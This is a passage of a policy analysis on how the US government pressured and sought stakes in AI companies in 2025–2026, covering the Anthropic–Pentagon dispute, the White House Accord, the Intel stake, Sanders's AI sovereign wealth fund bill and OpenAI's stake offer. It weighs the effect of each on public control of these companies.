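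On September 29 companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The audits will restrain the companies only if the auditors can see the most important systems and report bad results to someone who will act on them.

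| Episode | What the government compelled | What companies volunteered, perhaps under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Removal of Claude from Pentagon systems and contractors' military work | Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, but not the two in dispute |
| Mythos | Nothing publicly known | Briefings, access and free help with security |
| Fable 5 | A temporary restriction on access, under unclear authority | Nothing publicly known |
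| June order | Nothing | Access to models before release |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Safety teams and outside auditors |

Most of what the government obtained is in the right-hand column. It is hard to tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway. Anthropic had promoted AI safety for years and may have wanted outside auditors, but it also had a reason to improve its relations with the White House. Companies may also prefer a mild voluntary commitment to a strict law.

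### Who had the upper hand?

On one reading, the state prevailed over Anthropic. It dropped the company as a military supplier, found other suppliers, and persuaded two of three appeals judges that this was lawful. Anthropic then joined the president's Accord. But the label did not get Hegseth what he had demanded, because Anthropic kept both limits. The restriction on Fable 5 worked better, at least for a time. In these cases the government was more successful at stopping an AI company from doing something than at making it do something for the government.

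Another reading is that courts give owners some protection, and the contrast with China supports it. Chinese regulators halted Ant's stock market listing ten days after Jack Ma criticized them, and Ma had no judge to turn to. Trump banned Anthropic's products one day after Amodei's public refusal, but the company obtained a court order in less than a month and went on criticizing the government. American courts protected Anthropic from only part of the government's response. Neither ruling gave the company a right to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and no judge had ruled on the restriction on Fable 5.

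The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalization is already under way and expects it to advance in stages:

1. **Visibility.** Companies report on their models and computing clusters, and officials test the models.
2. **Conditional permission.** Officials get access to large training runs and a say over risky releases and who may use them.
3. **Operational integration.** Companies develop models for classified work, depend on military contracts, and devote some of their capacity to what the government wants.

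Outright nationalization would become a serious option only after a crisis or if these stages failed to satisfy the government. According to the Cairo Review, a system like the defense industry's is more likely, with private owners, security clearances and priority for the government in emergencies. Any of these could speed up the process: a model with dangerous new abilities, an important development that officials learn about too late, military dependence, or a Chinese breakthrough. The Review also warns that unpredictable interventions may push customers toward models that anyone can download, especially Chinese ones.

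The stages are a useful guide, but the first stage is too mild to count as soft nationalization, because a company that shows officials its test results still makes its own decisions. The Cairo Review itself describes the June order as "state access without formal state control". The Fable 5 restriction does count, because officials took over the decision about who could use the model. Whether soft nationalization is under way depends on whether officials do this again and whether Congress or the courts set rules for it.

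These episodes all took place under one president within about ten months, and most involved the same company, so they are closer to a single case than to five independent ones. Another administration might have accepted Anthropic's terms or put the same pressure on a different company. Amodei told employees in February that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump, though he was not a neutral observer. The episodes are better evidence of what existing laws allow than of how governments usually behave. If the September ruling stands, any future president's defense secretary can use the 2018 law in the same way.

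### Restraining owners and restraining the president

People worried about concentrated power often want to restrain both AI owners and the government, but these aims conflicted in the Anthropic dispute. One of Anthropic's limits would have kept the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. When the appeals court upheld the label, it strengthened the state against an AI owner but also weakened one of the few barriers to a use of AI that could threaten citizens.

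Hegseth's side has a good democratic argument too. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and next time a company's conditions might serve its owners instead of the public. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, accepts that courts should review national-security claims. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

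Lin's ruling helped a very rich company, but it also protected people with much less power. Thirty-eight people who work in AI had told the court that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's dangers. If the government can ruin a company for criticizing it, employees and smaller firms will have even more reason to stay quiet.

A contract is a weak way to limit surveillance. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed the contract's terms, a later chief executive could drop them, and the Pentagon could buy from a company that never asked for them. Congress could instead ban the surveillance, whichever company supplied the model. A ban would limit the president without giving an AI owner a veto, but someone would still need enough access and independence to check whether the military complied.

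## Public shares in AI firms

A government can also try to influence a company by owning part of it. In August 2025 the US government acquired a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel. In 2026 a socialist senator, a Republican president and OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI companies. Whether such a stake would restrain AI owners depends on the rights that come with the shares.

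### How the government came to own a tenth of Intel

In early August 2025, President Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. gov't will take a 9.9% ownership stake in Intel*). Later that month he announced a deal and told reporters, "I said, 'I think you should pay us 10% of your company ..." (Fortune, 2025).

The government paid with $5.7 billion in grants it already owed Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion it owed under a program to make secure chips for the military. The deal used both sums to buy 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47, which was below the market price. Intel got the $5.7 billion on August 27 and issued 274.6 million of the shares. The rest went into escrow, and the government receives them as it pays for the military program.

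Intel (2025) disclosed that the Commerce Department, which holds the government's shares, must usually vote them as the company's board recommends. The department can vote freely only on proposals that would break the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It has no board seat and no special right to information. If every shareholder votes, those who want to overrule the board now need more than 55 percent of the other shares rather than just over half, so the stake slightly strengthens Intel's managers.

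The government also gave up some of the control it already had. The deal released Intel from most of the conditions attached to its grants and canceled the government's right to reclaim $2.2 billion it had paid earlier or to share in the profits from that money.

One clause does give Intel a strong reason to keep its factories until the clause expires in 2030. If the company stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government may buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. At a market price of $100, the government would gain about $19 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

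Congress did not vote on the deal, and plaintiffs have sued on the grounds that a vote was required. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the summer of 2026, count 30 announced federal investments of this kind, worth $26.7 billion. They contrast these with the rescues of 2008 and 2009, which responded to a crisis and ended once it had passed. In those rescues, the government took about 60 percent of General Motors and sold its last shares around 2013.

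### The proposals of 2026

| | Legal form | Control rights | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Purchase with money already promised as grants | Votes that must nearly always follow the board | Completed in August 2025, challenged in court |
| Sanders's bill | One-time tax, payable in new shares | Half the votes in every class of shares, plus board seats | In committee |
| OpenAI's offer | Donation of up to 5 percent | None announced | Under discussion in July 2026 |
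| Trump's idea | Voluntary stakes | None announced | No details public by July 2026 |

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so someone who had owned 20 percent of the company would then own 10 percent.

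The Treasury would get half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters, would be left with about 25 percent. Half the votes would let the government block a proposal, but not pass one that every private shareholder opposed. A buyback of private shares would give the government a majority. If a company with 100 government shares and 100 private shares bought back 10 of the private ones, the government would hold 100 of the remaining 190, or nearly 53 percent.

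A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and choose its directors. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this reduced profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. That may not protect them much, since Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 despite a similar rule.

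The bill calls this a tax, but the state would come to own half of each company without paying for it. That is partial nationalization, and expropriation of the half the state takes. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the measure as unconstitutional.

OpenAI's version is much smaller. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the leading AI companies to each give the government a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1 to 5 percent. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent is worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each US resident.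 The government could pay out that money only once, by selling the shares. A fund that kept them and paid out 5 percent of their value annually would give each person about $6 a year.

Altman met Sanders in June and told him he supported the principle but not the 50 percent figure. According to Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?*, Sanders's spokesman said Altman had not committed to giving the public decision-making power either.

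Trump has been vaguer, saying on June 5, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The stakes he has discussed would be voluntary. Officials have considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children, or into a national fund, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Trump called for a national fund in February 2025, but none formally exists. The Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven says an executive order cannot create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

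### Votes, dividends and the right to sell

A public stake restrains a company's owners mainly through votes. Five percent of the votes would have little effect in a company whose founders hold a majority, and non-voting shares would have none. OpenAI's offer would therefore share some of the owners' gains without limiting what they do, unless the shares came with special rights.

If the government keeps its shares, citizens will receive money from them only if the companies pay dividends. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per resident. But the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah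 points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not typically pay dividends.

Anthropic would have to pay out $65 billion a year for its dividend to equal 5 percent of its $1.3 trillion value, with half going to the fund and half to private shareholders. Its entire revenue, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, is $68 billion a year. The $1,000 payments would therefore have to wait until AI companies earned far more than they do now.

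The commission could instead sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake in each company would shrink from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. Citizens would get their money sooner but would gradually lose the votes that let the fund restrain the owners.

Avi-Yonah concludes that the government should care more about control than revenue. He recommends a golden share, which carries a veto over important decisions. The Chinese state holds golden shares in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, Britain used them to keep some control of the utilities it privatized, and the Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel. A golden share with no claim on profits would be almost the opposite of the Intel stake, because it would let the government block decisions but not profit from the company's growth.

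### Paying citizens and giving them control

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. The proposals could all pay people the same amount.

- Under a **universal basic income**, the government sends everyone cash. Citizens influence the companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
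- Under a **sovereign wealth fund**, the government owns shares for the public. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives its dividends if a company moves abroad.
- Under **universal basic capital**, each citizen owns shares personally and can vote them without going through the state.

Sanders's bill would create a sovereign wealth fund that holds voting shares. A fund of donated non-voting shares would be closer to a basic income, because the government would collect money but have no say as a shareholder. Shares in Trump Accounts would be a form of universal basic capital, but millions of small shareholders might find it hard to act together. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively could give citizens more control than scattered private holdings.

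The case for giving people control as well as money is that a government may stop paying citizens whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version in which each citizen owns some machines and can switch them off, much as workers can go on strike. They also give a reason to think cash payments could last. Taxpayers in rich countries have for decades supported many people whose labor earns little, especially the elderly. But the elderly vote and have working relatives, so their pensions are only modest evidence that payments would last in a country where hardly anyone's work is needed.

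A sovereign wealth fund protects citizens from this danger only if they control the government. If they don't, the fund gives rulers votes in the most important companies and an income that does not depend on citizens. Shares owned by individual citizens are harder for a ruler to redirect, though a ruler who controlled the courts could still confiscate them.

### The case for public ownership

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go further than Senator Sanders and nationalize AI companies, but only if the companies fail. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that AI models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are almost as good. The companies may therefore never make enough profit for their investors, even though many people find their products useful.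 If the companies collapsed, the government could run their research as national laboratories and their computers as a public utility. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

A failing company would be much easier to take over than a successful one. Its shares would be cheap enough for the government to compensate the owners, and the company would need help, as the East India Company did in 1773. But Schneier and Nathan Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels, and the best researchers might leave for any remaining private labs. Investors did not reject Anthropic when it went public three months after the essay appeared.

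Avi-Yonah's argument does not depend on failure, because he thinks advanced AI could do so much damage that the government needs regular control over it. American states and cities used to control railways, power companies and ice plants as public utilities, by setting their prices and supervising their management. Congress could do most of this by law without owning shares. A golden share has the advantage that officials could veto a dangerous decision that no rule had anticipated, but they could also use the veto to punish a company they disliked.

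### The case against

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a minority government stake would replace competition with politics. Officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and nobody knows in advance which will work. It argues for broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry instead. This is a good argument against stakes in a few favored companies, but a weaker one against Sanders's bill, which would take the same share of every large AI company.

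Taking the same share of every company creates a different problem, because an owner of half of each competitor gains little when one takes customers from another and may prefer that they all charge more. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating competitors, because the government's directors at every company would pursue the same goals.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* objects that a government with a share of the profits "inevitably" ends up directing the company. General Motors is a reason to doubt that this is inevitable, since the government owned most of the company and then sold its whole stake within about five years. Officials don't need shares to give a company orders. The Pentagon was a customer when it tried to dictate Anthropic's terms in 2026, and the government restricted access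 to Fable 5 without using a shareholder's vote.

### Does a stake make the regulator a partner?

Many critics fear that a regulator who profits from a company will stop restraining it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

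The government already collects 21 cents of each extra dollar of AI companies' profit through the corporate tax. A 5 percent stake would entitle it to about 4 cents of the remaining 79, and a 50 percent stake to almost 40. OpenAI's offer would therefore add little to the government's financial interest in the industry, whereas Sanders's bill would nearly triple it. Under the bill, regulation that reduced AI companies' profits by $10 billion would cost the public about $6 billion, instead of $2.1 billion.

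A small stake can still distort policy if the government owns part of one company but not its rivals. The government collects 21 cents in tax on a dollar of profit, whichever American chipmaker earns it. Because it owns Intel shares, it gains about 8 cents more when Intel earns that dollar.

Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*, finds that federal departments promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of technology companies, including Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to consider Intel for their chips, according to New York Times reporting that Mallaby describes. Intel's shares had risen almost 400 percent by the summer of 2026, far more than those of other chipmakers, though Lutnick's calls may explain only a little of the rise.

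This is favoritism, but it amounts to fusion only if the government has also stopped restraining Intel, for example by dropping an investigation. There is no clear evidence of that yet. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants similar treatment, because investors would pay more for OpenAI's shares if they expected the government to bring it customers. If so, the 5 percent would be offered mainly in exchange for the government's help rather than as a gift to the public.

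A government can profit from a company it regulates without owning shares in it, as in the case of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China for security reasons. In August 2025, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for permission to sell them. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, with 25 percent going to the government.

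On those terms, every $1 billion of H200 sales would bring the government $250 million, so it would make money by relaxing its own security rule. This conflict of interest is more direct than the one created by the Intel stake, which pays only if the shares rise or Intel pays dividends. The arrangement still falls short of fusion, because Trump's announcement did not cover Nvidia's newest chips, and members of Congress from both parties criticized the sales.

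### Voters and the new Congress

The many Americans who worry about AI don't necessarily want the government to own it. In a 2025 Harvard Institute of Politics poll that Hajdari cites, about 70 percent of college students saw AI as a threat to their future jobs. These students might want a public stake, a tax, a ban or only help with retraining. Even people who like the idea of an annual check from AI companies may oppose having politicians choose the companies' directors, so a poll that asked only about sharing the profits would be weak evidence of support for Sanders's bill.

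When Sanders introduced the bill, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. They will then control the committees and could use hearings and subpoenas to examine the Intel deal and any talks between the White House and AI companies.

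The bill expires with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and nothing suggests that two-thirds of Congress wants to take half of every large AI company. Democrats could get a tax through the Senate with a simple majority using budget reconciliation, but that procedure excludes measures with only incidental effects on the budget. A tax payable in shares might qualify, but the board seats and the forced separation of AI businesses from their parent companies probably would not.

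The midterms have therefore made a public stake more likely, but mostly a stake that leaves the owners in charge. Trump and Altman both favor a small voluntary stake, and neither has offered the public voting rights. Democrats who want to restrain the owners would have to insist on voting rights or a veto, and might have to accept a smaller stake in return.
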